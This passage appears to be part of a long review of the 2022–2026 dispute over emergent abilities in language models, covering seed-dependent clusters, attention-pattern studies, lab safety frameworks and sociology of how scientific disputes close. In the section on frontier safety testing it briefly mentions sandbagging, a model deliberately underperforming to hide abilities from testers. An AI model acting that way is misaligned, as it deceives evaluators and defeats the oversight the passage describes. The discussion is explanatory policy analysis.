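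In the question-forming task, the clusters can correspond to different learned rules. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, English speakers move the main verb's "does" to the front. A model can instead learn to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, which produces nonsense here but works on every question in its training data. Models with three layers scored around 70 percent and applied neither rule consistently. Among models with six layers, most scored 100 percent by consistently applying the correct rule, and some scored zero by consistently applying the wrong one.

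### Do the clusters survive a continuous metric?

Two clusters in exact-match accuracy could still be a product of the scoring. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the highest loss on any single token of each correct answer and averaged it over the test, which gave a measure that changes continuously with the model's probabilities. They used the worst token because errors are rare and averaging over all the tokens would hide them, though a sceptic could object that this is a harsh choice even for a continuous measure. The addition runs still formed two clusters, although on the counting task the failing cluster became more spread out.

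That objection doesn't apply to the MMLU and question-forming experiments, which used ordinary loss. If the MMLU losses came from a single cluster, a statistical test found, chance would produce a split at least this marked less than once in 1,000 times. The split in the question-forming losses was also statistically significant. The losses on training text, plotted the same way, formed one smooth hump, so the split was specific to particular tasks.

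The MMLU result is largely about whether a model learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so the team took a finished model, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When these questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10 percent the runs split into two clusters, and above 20 percent all 80 scored about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing, or better. Runs in the lower cluster hadn't learned the format at all, and many in the upper cluster had learned little beyond it.

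Model size had a similar effect. With 10 percent MMLU questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored at about the level of guessing or better with every seed, while the smaller version did so with only some seeds. This is the closest the experiments come to a large language model, and the seeds only simulate independent training runs.

### An average that no run achieves

Suppose that every run scores either 25 or 90 percent on some test, and that the share of successful runs rises with model size.

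| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31.5% | 25% |
| 20% | 38% | 25% |
| 40% | 51% | 25% |
| 60% | 64% | 90% |

The average rises steadily from 31.5 to 64 percent, but no run scores between 25 and 90. If a laboratory trains one model at the smallest of these sizes and one at the largest, it has a 54 percent chance of seeing a jump from 25 to 90, a 42 percent chance of no change, and a 4 percent chance of a drop from 90 to 25. All three outcomes would come from the same gradual change in probability.

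Differences between random seeds could also explain some of the curves that fall before they rise, which Wei considered the best examples of emergence. On the counting task, average accuracy dropped as the models got wider and later recovered. Accuracy among the successful runs kept improving with width, but over part of the range fewer runs succeeded. Wei had doubted that changing the metric would remove such a curve. Separating the successful runs from the failures removed this one without changing the metric.

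Forecasters therefore need to predict the share of runs that succeed, because even an exact forecast of the average, 64 percent, would miss any single run by 26 or 39 points. Estimating that share from small models takes many runs. If one run in ten succeeds, there is about a 35 percent chance that ten runs will all fail and the ability will look absent.

### Attention patterns in the Pythia models

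Zhao and colleagues mostly compared finished models. In June 2026, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined when an ability appears in each training run and what changes at that moment. It used the collection from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 training runs to the open Pythia family. The collection has ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with a copy of each model saved every thousand training steps, or about 2 billion tokens.

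The models had to copy a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and identify who was receiving something in a sentence about John and Mary. An ability counted as present once the correct token was the most probable one. Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string. All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

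In the runs the paper plots, the probability of the correct token stays close to zero and then rises sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The paper presents this as evidence against the mirage argument, because probability is a continuous measure. But a graph of the loss would have been a better test, because early progress can be hard to see on a graph of probability too. If the probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the line barely moves, although the loss has fallen by half, from 9.2 to 4.6 nats.

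The experiments on the models' internals are more convincing. An attention pattern is the set of weights that an attention head gives to earlier tokens. The researchers took the patterns from the first saved copy of a model that could do a task and inserted them, one head at a time, into the copy saved just before it. They then inserted the 16 most helpful patterns together. This recovered most of the missing performance without changing the rest of the earlier copy, which suggests that it had mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

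Some of the patterns are easy to interpret. For copying, one head learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token it should copy, the same split as in an induction head. In the sentence about John and Mary, one head first put much of its attention on John, then shifted most of it to Mary. The researchers tested one prompt at a time and picked the 16 heads by their effect on that prompt, so the recovery may look somewhat better than it would on fresh examples.

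Performance also jumped at different times on different prompts for the same task. Even among the ten largest models, only seven could copy every string in a wider set. A benchmark averages over many such items, so its score could rise gradually while the model learns each item suddenly.

### Why a pattern takes so long to find

To see what makes a pattern hard to learn, the researchers trained small models on artificial tasks with a known solution. In one, the model receives 16 bits and must predict, for each output bit, whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The loss fell in steps, with long flat stretches between them. The step they examined came when two heads began attending to the right three bits for one output. When the researchers biased the attention towards the correct bits from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately.

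Longer inputs made the search harder. In another task, each cell in a row changes colour according to its neighbours. With 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps unless they received the same kind of nudge. More attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately.

The paper argues that larger models succeed more often because they learn the patterns sooner. For example, if a small model's runs were equally likely to jump at any point between steps 50,000 and 250,000, about 47 percent would succeed, because the Pythia runs stop at step 143,000. If a larger model learned twice as fast, all its runs would jump by step 125,000 and succeed.

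This explanation fits some of Zhao and colleagues' results less well. They trained their counting and addition models until performance on the training lengths stopped improving, so some failed runs may have learned a different solution rather than needed more training.

### What this gives each side

Some abrupt changes that scoring doesn't explain support the case for emergence. Induction heads show up in a difference in loss, and clusters of success and failure remain under continuous measures, as did the thresholds that Du and colleagues found. Schaeffer's claim that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric is too strong for these cases.

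This partly supports the critics, because the share of successful runs grows gradually with model size. The ability doesn't require any particular size, apart from a minimum that may be far below the size at which people first notice it. But the smoothness comes from repeating the training, not from rescoring the answers. A company that trains one very large model has only one run, so its users get a model that either has the ability or lacks it.

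It is uncertain how much of this applies to very large models. The Pythia experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters and tested elementary abilities, and the paper leaves open whether the results extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. On ordinary benchmarks, seeds seem to matter much less. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among their 50 runs, although runs with similar accuracy agreed only moderately on individual answers. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) found that differences between seeds in models with 7 billion parameters were generally well below the uncertainty from a benchmark's limited number of items.

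Those results don't rule out clusters on other tasks, because the 7-billion-parameter models may have been too large or too small for success to depend on chance. Finding out would require training models of that size many times, on tasks that only some of them can learn.

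## How the question is described in 2026

By 2026 researchers had good evidence that scoring rules create some jumps in performance and that others remain under finer measures. Seven texts from that year, ranging from books to a reading group's slides, differ in how they interpret this evidence. Some treat the jumps as an artifact of measurement, some call the matter unresolved, and some hold that at least a few jumps are real. These texts show how people write about the dispute, not what most researchers believe, and several give it only a paragraph or two of background.

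### An artifact of measurement

Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group discussed the mirage paper in March 2026. Under the heading "Is this real?", the presenters summed up the paper's answer as "no". Schaeffer and his co-authors had written only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages.

The presenters illustrated the argument with a formula, in which x is the logarithm of the number of parameters:

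accuracy = exp(−A × e^(−αx))

The example uses A = 10,000 and α = 10. If the logarithm is natural, accuracy climbs from 10 to 90 percent while the model grows by only 36 percent. With the α that Kaplan and colleagues measured for loss on general text, 0.076, the same climb would take more than 10¹⁷ times as many parameters. Most of the steepness in the example therefore comes from assuming that loss falls very fast as the model grows.

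Under the last heading, "Should we care?", the presenters raised some doubts. They pointed out that phase transitions are common in mathematics and gave the example of cliques in random graphs. Suppose each pair of 1,000 points is linked with the same small probability. A clique of four is a set of four points that are all linked to one another. When the link probability is 1.7 percent, there is about one such clique on average. Because a clique needs six links, halving the link probability divides that average by 64, and doubling the probability multiplies the average by 64. Cliques therefore go from very unlikely to almost certain over a narrow range of link probabilities. Exact match involves the same multiplication, but the cliques are really there, and anyone who knows the formula can calculate the link probability at which to expect them.

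Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, also lean towards the measurement explanation. They cite the mirage paper for the claim that exact-match scoring makes abilities look sudden, and Snell and colleagues for the finding that fine-tuning brings out abilities in smaller models. They conclude that emergence "may reflect our evaluation methods". Snell and colleagues' work is awkward support for that conclusion, since two of their thresholds remained under a continuous metric.

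Griffiths and Musolesi then asked how much of an ability is present at each model size, rather than when it appears. They trained four small models on Wikipedia text and tested whether they could identify who did what to whom in a sentence, with partial credit for overlapping answers. At each size they compared a model fine-tuned on the task with one whose pre-trained layers were frozen and one with untrained layers. Their emergence score is the frozen model's advantage over the untrained model, as a share of the fine-tuned model's advantage over the untrained model.

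| Parameters, without embeddings | Untrained layers | Frozen layers | Fully fine-tuned | Emergence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

Emergence in this sense declines as the models grow, even though the larger models are better at the task. The experiment shows how much a model learns before fine-tuning, but it doesn't test whether Wei or Schaeffer was right about jumps.

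### An open dispute

In their October 2026 textbook, van Duijn and colleagues reproduce eight of the 2022 graphs and then report that the suddenness "has been contested" and that the abilities "might be a mirage". In their caption to a figure from the 2023 paper, they write less cautiously that the abilities "evaporate" when the metric changes.

The textbook also describes loss and token probability as following a "smooth, predictable power law". This is a fair description of loss on general text but not on every task, as the kink in LaMDA's loss showed. The passage covers the 2022 claim and the 2023 reply but not the later experiments. Two pages later, however, the same chapter describes a grokking model that "suddenly finds a generalizing solution".

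Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, credit the 2023 paper with "sparking ongoing debate". Their models had to guess a password-like string by combining facts from different places, such as a relative's name and year of birth. An S-shaped curve with a threshold at about 50 billion parameters fit the results better than a power law. They consider their results consistent with a phase transition but say they tested too few models to be sure.

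This is very weak evidence. The curve has four adjustable numbers, and Steele and Katz fitted it to three of their own models and one result from earlier literature. They themselves call the threshold highly speculative. They also scored each trial as a success or a failure, the kind of scoring that the paper they cite warns about.

*From Approximation to Emergence* offers a more practical way to handle the disagreement. It defines a pass-or-fail ability as the probability that a hidden, continuous score exceeds a threshold, much like Barak's hurdle. It then recommends several checks before anyone claims emergence:

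- replace exact match with a continuous score where possible
- separate the test items by difficulty
- vary the prompts and remove the solved examples
- look inside the model for a measure that changes before the visible jump

A claim gets stronger with each check it passes. The claim about induction heads is strong because the jump appears in a difference in loss and researchers know the mechanism. The MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found remains under a different metric, but the only evidence for it is scores. The last check is hard to apply to GPT-3's addition, the most famous example, because outside researchers could query the model but not examine its parameters.

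### Some real transitions

In a November 2026 survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, Barez and colleagues ask whether emergence is an artifact of the metrics used to measure it, and answer that metric choice "does explain some reported cases" but not all. Their counterexamples are sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and in internal representations during single training runs. The survey isn't entirely independent of this evidence, because Naomi Saphra, one of its authors, also worked on one of the studies it cites here. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

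Barez and colleagues also describe a theory of why loss can look smooth while abilities jump. A model may learn many separate skills, each abruptly. Because some skills are useful far more often than others, the model picks them up at different times, and the total loss falls steadily.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* cites the mirage paper and disagrees with it. It reports that capabilities "arise sharply" even under a continuous metric, the probability of the correct token.

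That reply addresses a simplified version of the 2023 argument. The paper, like Barez and colleagues and the Stanford presenters, attributes the supposed mirage to "discontinuous" metrics, but Schaeffer and his co-authors also blamed nonlinear ones such as exact match. Probability is itself a nonlinear function of the loss, so a steep probability curve doesn't refute them. Six of the seven texts name the 2023 paper, always for its argument about metrics, and none of those passages mentions its second argument, that many tests had too few items to detect weak abilities.

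### What they agree on

Most of these authors accept that a scoring rule can make gradual improvement look like a jump, and that this explains some of the published cases. They consider a jump better evidence of a real change if it remains under a finer measure.

Three sources don't fit the view that the mirage argument explains some jumps but not others. The caption in van Duijn and colleagues' textbook uses the word "evaporate", which implies that no jumps remain. The Stanford slides answer "no", although the presenters later express doubts. The paper on attention patterns takes the opposite position, rejecting the mirage argument without granting that it explains any cases.

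### Planning for sudden abilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, says little about metrics. Its section on future capabilities warns that specific abilities "can emerge unpredictably" even while overall performance improves steadily. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and can't yet tell whether new forecasting methods will help.

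Performance on the addition of large numbers jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. The jumps on most of the 2022 graphs came with larger models, whereas this one came from a change in the prompt. This kind of jump may matter even more for safety, because an ability that needs only a better prompt can appear in a model that a company has already tested and released.

The review uses forecasts, mainly of broad trends. It reports, for example, that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete had been doubling about every seven months. A government can't tell from such a trend when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill. Even with a correct forecast of a model's benchmark score, the model's effects outside the laboratory would remain uncertain, because the link between scores and effects is poorly understood.

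Test results depend heavily on the choice of prompts and items, so it is hard to be confident that a model can't do something dangerous. According to the review, policymakers risk either underestimating abilities that emerge rapidly or overreacting to advances that may have little practical effect.

### Testing as an early warning

The leading laboratories rely mainly on repeated testing. Google DeepMind (2024), in introducing its safety framework, defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. It promised to run early-warning tests "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". In the February 2025 version, it described an "alert threshold" for these tests and planned to evaluate any model that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities.

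An alert level works only if some tested model scores between it and the danger level. If the alert level had been 20 percent accuracy and the danger level 60 percent, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition would have passed both between the two largest versions. Testing copies of the model saved during training could have caught the rise earlier, if it was gradual enough.

Google DeepMind (2025) relies less on this warning by applying some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026, when the company also added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas.

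Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to produce the analysis. These rules apply to leaps that Anthropic has already noticed. The company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

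One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI systems that automate AI research, does involve a forecast. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling of the normal rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the increase. This requires an estimate of how fast progress would normally be. But an overall measure could barely change while one dangerous ability improved sharply, for the same reason that GPT-3's sudden improvement at addition did not show up in its average loss on text.

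In the 2023 trial version of its framework, OpenAI made its preparedness team responsible for "evaluations, monitoring, and forecasting of risks". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced that version. AI Lab Watch's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes a combination of cheap tests that OpenAI can run often and rarer, more rigorous investigations. OpenAI also treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, which is a sensible precaution if a better prompt can produce a jump in performance.

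Frequent testing helps only where good tests exist. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists areas for which the company is still developing evaluations, including autonomous replication and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Sandbagging is a particular problem because an ability that a model hides from testers could later seem to appear suddenly.

Safety policies vary across the wider industry. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares companies' published policies, finds that nine address how often to run evaluations and twelve address accountability.

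Researchers hope to get earlier warnings from inside the models. Barez and colleagues outline a procedure in which a developer sets an acceptable range for an internal measure in advance, monitors the measure during training, intervenes if it leaves that range, and then tests the model again. They know of no published system that carries out the whole procedure at scale. They also point out that nearly all evidence for such warning signs is retrospective, because researchers found the signs after they knew what the model had learned.

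In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that evaluations of its upcoming model Astra "over the past few days" had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The speed of the announcement doesn't show that the ability appeared suddenly. Showing that it did would require comparable scores from earlier models or saved copies of Astra, and showing that it was unpredictable would require a record of what OpenAI had expected.

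## What kind of ending this was

Companies wrote their safety policies without deciding whether emergent abilities were a mirage, and researchers moved on to new questions without anyone announcing an answer to the old one. Philosophers and sociologists of science have studied how disputes end, and their categories help to show whether one side won this one, the two sides compromised or lost interest, or they are still arguing.

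### How scientific disputes end

In *Scientific controversies* (1987), edited by Engelhardt and Caplan, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished three ways a dispute can end, which Vallverdú summarizes in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (2005). A dispute ends in resolution when epistemic factors, such as evidence and reasoning, settle it. It ends in closure, in McMullin's narrow sense, when non-epistemic factors such as politics or ethics stop it, for example through a new law. It ends in abandonment when the participants stop pursuing it, often because they have died.

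In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, another chapter of the book, Beauchamp (1987) asked whether ethical theory can settle moral controversies. He found the ordinary word "closure" too vague, because it covers both a final resolution and an ending that falls short of one, so he separated five senses. The table follows Vallverdú's account of them and adds what each would mean for emergent abilities.

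| Kind of closure | How the dispute ends | What it would look like here |
|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | A decisive argument or result settles it | Rescoring removes every jump, or fails to remove any |
| Consensus | The participants accept the results so far as good enough, though none is decisive | Researchers agree to treat most jumps as artefacts |
| Procedural | They follow steps that somebody laid down in advance | A committee sets a test for jumps, and everyone accepts the outcome |
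| Natural death | They turn to new problems and forget the old one | Research on jumps stops |
| Negotiation | They make a pact that gives each side something it wants | The two sides agree on a joint statement |

The dispute did not end by procedural closure. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checks that could serve as a procedure, but no committee has imposed them on the field, and the NeurIPS award was not a ruling on the dispute. Politics did not end it either. The House Science Committee described the 2022 paper as "debunked", but this had no visible effect on the research.

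### The air tyre

In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Pinch and Bijker described two other ways to end a dispute. In rhetorical closure, a supposedly decisive experiment or argument ends the debate for the wider scientific community, although the specialists closest to it, whom they call the core set, know its weaknesses.

They give an example from solar physics. In 1967 Robert Dicke reported that the Sun was wider at its equator than from pole to pole. This would have offered another explanation for an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Explaining that oddity had been one of the main successes of Einstein's general relativity. Henry Hill's later measurement contradicted Dicke's. Whenever the question came up again, people cited Hill's result, and nobody explored its possible loopholes.

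The other way is closure by redefinition of the problem, which Pinch and Bijker illustrate with the bicycle's air tyre. Dunlop and other supporters offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists, who rode high-wheeled bicycles, didn't consider vibration a problem. Most engineers thought the tyre was a monstrosity, and the public found it ugly and comical.

Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators laughed when it came onto the track, but stopped when it outpaced all its rivals. Handicappers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable start against low-wheeled bicycles with air tyres, and before long no serious racer used anything else. Cyclists and the public had accepted the tyre as the answer to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible, without needing to be convinced about vibration.

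Pinch and Bijker point out that this ending wasn't logically necessary. A critic could have replied that speed isn't a bicycle's most important quality, or that a race track is a poor test of how a bicycle performs on ordinary roads.

### One question becomes several

The question in the title of the 2023 paper, whether emergent abilities are a mirage, seems to call for a yes or a no. By 2026 researchers were working on narrower questions:

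- Does the choice of metric shape the curve?
- Can anyone forecast a larger model's score?
- Does an ability appear suddenly in a single training run?

The answers no longer fall neatly into two camps. An ability could appear abruptly in every run, become gradually more common as models grow, look steeper under exact match than under partial credit, and still be predictable from rare successes in small models. Someone who believed all of this would partly agree with both Wei and Schaeffer and his co-authors.

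The 2024 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues, a team that included all three of the mirage paper's authors, is the best evidence that one of the parties changed the question. They sum up earlier work as showing that unpredictable changes "can be artifacts of researchers' analyses", then ask why predicting specific abilities has "remained elusive". They also write that metrics such as the Brier score "can hide emergent behavior at times". That phrase is surprising from proponents of the mirage argument, because a metric can only hide behaviour that exists. One loosely chosen verb doesn't prove a change of mind, but the whole paper is about the new question.

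Wei had moved in the same direction in 2023, when he wrote that a smooth metric would be very significant if it could predict the score people care about. So both sides had come to see forecasting as the important problem. Forecasting served much the same purpose as the bicycle race, because a forecast succeeds or fails regardless of which metric or axis someone prefers.

The comparison with the air tyre is imperfect, because the tyre won its races so convincingly that the alternatives disappeared, while forecasters have a mixed record. The dispute over emergence has produced agreement on what to test, which is a smaller achievement than agreement on the result.

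What "emergent" should mean is a different sort of question. McMullin distinguished disputes about facts, disputes about theory, and disputes about principles, which concern the methods and basic assumptions of research. Vallverdú describes disputes about principles as the hardest to resolve. No experiment can show whether an ability should count as emergent if it needs examples in the prompt, or if it improves smoothly but depends on a new internal mechanism. Researchers have responded by proposing more definitions, so readers now have to check which one an author is using.

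### What each side gave up

The case for calling the ending a compromise rests on what particular people conceded. The table lists the main concessions.

| Who | What they gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wei (2023) | A literal break in the curve, since more model sizes might make it look continuous | Users want exact answers, and at least one loss curve has a kink |
| Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) | Any claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities | Scoring and small tests explain some of the published jumps |
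| Barak (2023) | The inference from a sharp score to sharp underlying progress | Some tasks fail completely if one step is wrong |
| Koyejo (2024) | Measurement as the whole explanation | Measurement matters as much as what the models are doing |
| Du and colleagues (2024) | Model size as the measure of scale, and steepness as a requirement | Some thresholds remain under continuous metrics |
| Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) | Continuous metrics as a cure for unpredictability | The way testers score multiple choice makes it hard to forecast |

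The concessions by Wei, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo matter most because they had made the original claims. Barak and Du's team joined the argument later and had less at stake. Zhao and colleagues aren't in the table because they had defended neither side, but their distinction between single runs and averages made a compromise easier.

Some of these concessions were minor. The 2022 definition had never required a literal break in the curve, so Wei could give it up without changing the definition. Schaeffer's mirage paper put its concession in a section on limitations, where few readers of the press coverage would have found it. Schaeffer's 2024 finding about the Brier score was a larger concession, because the mirage paper had used that score the year before to make LaMDA's jumps disappear.

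### Did anyone negotiate?

Vallverdú describes negotiation closure as a deliberate pact in which the participants decide on an ending that serves their intellectual and social interests, and he warns against confusing this with consensus. Wei and the mirage authors made no such pact. They made their concessions separately, in a blog post, a limitations section, a magazine interview and a later paper.

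This difficulty remains even though Beauchamp calls closure an outcome and not a process, because he adds that telling the senses of closure apart requires asking which processes lead to the outcome. If the outcome alone were enough, an ending in which both sides give something up might count as negotiated however they reached it. But without any bargaining, little distinguishes negotiation from consensus.

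Beauchamp also says that his fifth sense is stipulative, meaning that he chose the definition for his own purposes. If Vallverdú keeps to Beauchamp's order, that sense is negotiation. Beauchamp's purpose was to develop a policy for settling moral controversies, which are very different from a dispute over graphs of test scores.

Still, the exchange somewhat resembled slow bargaining in public. Wei named a result that would matter to him, and other researchers tried to produce it. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" narrowed its main claim before publication, though it is unclear whether reviewers asked for this.

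The ending was therefore "negotiated" only in the loose sense that each side gave up part of its claim and nobody declared either side right. "Redefinition" is more accurate, because the concessions became easy to make once people were asking different questions.

### Did the critics simply win?

A defender of the mirage paper could say that sound argument seems to have settled the dispute, and that calling the ending a compromise is too generous to the other side. Schaeffer and his co-authors argued that metrics produce jumps and rescored GPT-3's answers to prove it, and nobody has shown that they were wrong about those answers.

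The narrow claim was settled by sound argument. Vallverdú, drawing on Engelhardt, separates sound arguments whose rules of evidence depend on the participants' history and culture from those whose rules don't. Converting per-token accuracy into exact-match accuracy is clearly an argument of the second kind. Choosing between exact match and partial credit is closer to the first, because it depends on what people want from an answer.

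But Wei and colleagues, as well as the BIG-bench researchers, had already raised the narrow claim as a possibility in 2022, so it was never the main point of disagreement. The critics added a general explanation, a much better demonstration and far more publicity.

They did less well on the points where people really disagreed. Later experiments found thresholds and clusters that remained under continuous measures. Schaeffer had also expected people to be able to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence, but a year later he helped explain why even ordinary benchmark scores were hard to predict.

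Vallverdú notes that even a sound argument can leave problems of method unsolved. The mirage argument proves that scoring can produce a jump, so anyone who reports a new jump now has to check whether scoring produced it. That is a lasting success for the argument, but it doesn't establish whether scoring produced any particular new jump.

### Did researchers lose interest?

Another explanation is that the dispute was never settled and people moved on. The original examples did stop being interesting, since by 2024 even many small models could do the arithmetic. Pinch and Bijker regard "moving on" and ignoring a problem as related to redefinition, so this explanation is hard to separate from settlement by redefinition.

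The end of the dispute looks more like a change of question than a loss of interest, because later researchers still drew on the earlier work. Ruan and colleagues tested their forecasts on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Researchers were still disputing the mirage paper by name in June 2026, and in November others published a method for forecasting scores that stay near zero in small models.

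Researchers did drop the question of how many of the published jumps come from scoring. *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge* (Kovaka and Novick, 2024) examines disputes of this type in biology. When several processes can produce the same phenomenon, biologists often argue about how frequently each one does. They rarely settle the matter and usually lose interest after years or decades.

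Their main example is the origin of species. By 1963 most biologists agreed that new species almost never form unless geography separates two populations. Theorists then showed that species could also form without such separation, later models relaxed the conditions required, and biologists used molecular methods to identify real cases. Biologists went on to argue about how common this was. Some now want to stop sorting cases into the two categories, and others doubt the distinction itself.

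The dispute over emergence followed a similar course in a few years. Wei and colleagues had treated the jumps as one phenomenon, and the mirage paper offered one main explanation for them. Other researchers then found several more causes, and some stopped asking whether a jump was real or an artefact. *From Approximation to Emergence*, for example, allows an ability to be emergent under one metric but not under another.

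Nobody has come close to an overall count. Wei's list has 137 abilities, and Schaeffer and his co-authors directly rescored only a handful of tasks. People gradually stopped arguing about this part of the dispute without settling it.

### Is the dispute still open?

The last rival explanation is that the dispute has not ended. According to Vallverdú, McMullin held that a scientific controversy exists only while substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides of a public disagreement. By that test, the claim that scoring can create a jump is no longer controversial, but the extent to which abilities are unpredictable still is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers as divided on that question.

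Pinch and Bijker treat agreement as a matter of degree and borrow a way of measuring it from the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar. As a claim becomes established, people drop the qualifying words around it. They go from saying "the experiments claim to show the existence of X" to "the experiments show the existence of X", and finally to "X exists".

By 2026 Barez and colleagues were stating without a qualifier that metric choice explains some cases. The broader claim hasn't settled in the same way. Van Duijn and colleagues hedge it in one place in their textbook but not in another. Qualifiers are only a rough measure of whether a claim has settled. Pinch and Bijker warn that the number of qualifiers also depends on whether someone is writing a research paper or a handbook, and the texts from 2026 are too few to represent the whole field.

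The parts of a dispute can end in different ways. According to Vallverdú, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal thinks of a controversy as beginning with a particular problem and spreading to others. Vallverdú proposes the term "fields of controversies" for clusters of related disputes that grow at different rates and end in different ways. His main example is the sweetener saccharin, which chemists discovered in 1878. The arguments over its safety lasted until 2000 and drew in toxicologists, sugar producers, governments and people with diabetes.

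The dispute over emergence is much smaller, but it divides in the same way:

| Question | Answer in late 2026 | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Can scoring create a jump? | Yes | Sound argument |
| How many of the published jumps did it create? | Unknown | Natural death |
| Are emergent abilities real or a mirage? | It depends on the ability and the definition | Redefinition |
| Can anyone forecast the next jump? | Sometimes, on tasks with known answers | Still open |
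| Do single training runs jump? | Yes in small models, unknown in the largest | Still open |

The questions about forecasting and about single runs in the largest models are still open, and most of the practical consequences depend on them. But they are more precise than the question of 2023, and researchers who disagree about them no longer have to be for or against emergence.

### Who had to agree?

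Pinch and Bijker couldn't find a close analogue of redefinition in their material from solar physics. They speculated that redefinition might work better in technology, because a technology has to satisfy several groups that want different things from it, whereas a scientific dispute often ends when one core set of specialists agrees.

Language models are both objects of research and commercial products, so the dispute involved several groups. The core set was the few teams that trained or rescored models to test claims about jumps in ability. Developers wanted to know what a model would be able to do before they paid to train it. Users wanted correct answers. Researchers who study the inside of models were looking for mechanisms, and complexity scientists wanted to protect an older meaning of "emergence". Policymakers wanted warning of dangerous abilities.

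These groups could all be interested in the same graph but have different questions about it. A developer can use a partial-credit score that a user would find worthless. These differences made the question easy to split, which fits what Pinch and Bijker expected. But one case doesn't show that the number of groups caused the split.

Vallverdú takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks redefinition is useful only for understanding limited and highly specialized controversies. The dispute over emergence gives him some support, because the new questions caught on mainly among specialists. The House Science Committee and much of the press continued to treat the old question as one with a yes-or-no answer. With the air tyre, by contrast, redefinition won over the public and the racing cyclists, while the engineers came to accept the tyre for reasons that Pinch and Bijker leave aside.

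For people outside the field, the mirage paper worked more like Hill's measurement of the Sun. It had a memorable title, a prize and a simple message, and they could cite it to end a discussion. The parallel isn't exact, because Hill's result meant more to the wider community than to the core set. The core set also valued the mirage paper and rejected only the broadest conclusions that others drew from it.

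Vallverdú calls accepting a finding on somebody else's authority "mimetic closure". In 1969 the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate after tests on rats. Three days later, Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow without having run their own tests. The American tests had used a ten-to-one mixture of cyclamate and saccharin, so even the original result was less straightforward than the ban suggested. A legislator who calls emergent abilities debunked is relying on the mirage paper in a similar way, and probably doesn't know about its limitations section.

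### Evasion or progress?

Havlík comes close to avoiding the question by redefining it, because no experiment on scaling could count against the new definition, and it doesn't help anyone predict whether the next model will have a dangerous skill.

The move to forecasting is different. Ganguli and colleagues had worried in 2022 that a harmful ability might appear without warning, and a reliable forecast would address that worry directly. Forecasts can also fail, and many have. Predicting abilities is harder than answering the old question, which suggests that people weren't turning to forecasting to escape the dispute.

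Deaven, in *Relative Significance Controversies in Evolutionary Biology*, defends disputes over the relative importance of causes on similar grounds. He argues that they can help scientists make predictions about new instances of a phenomenon, though some philosophers doubt that they have much scientific value. Something like this has happened with jumps. If a score jumps on long answers marked by exact match, researchers can now expect partial credit to smooth the curve. If it jumps on a multiple-choice test, they know to look at the probabilities of the wrong options. If there is only one run at each model size, they have reason to suspect luck.

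Kovaka and Novick add that this sort of progress has a drawback. As scientists discover more processes that can produce a phenomenon, they understand it better in general but have less justification for saying which process produced a particular instance.

GPT-3's three-digit addition, for example, was a clear case of emergence in 2022 and looked like a clear case of a harsh metric in 2023. By 2026 it could be the result of exact-match scoring, a real acceleration in learning, the large size gap between the two biggest models, a lucky or unlucky random seed, or a combination of these. Outsiders can't do much to narrow the list without access to the model.

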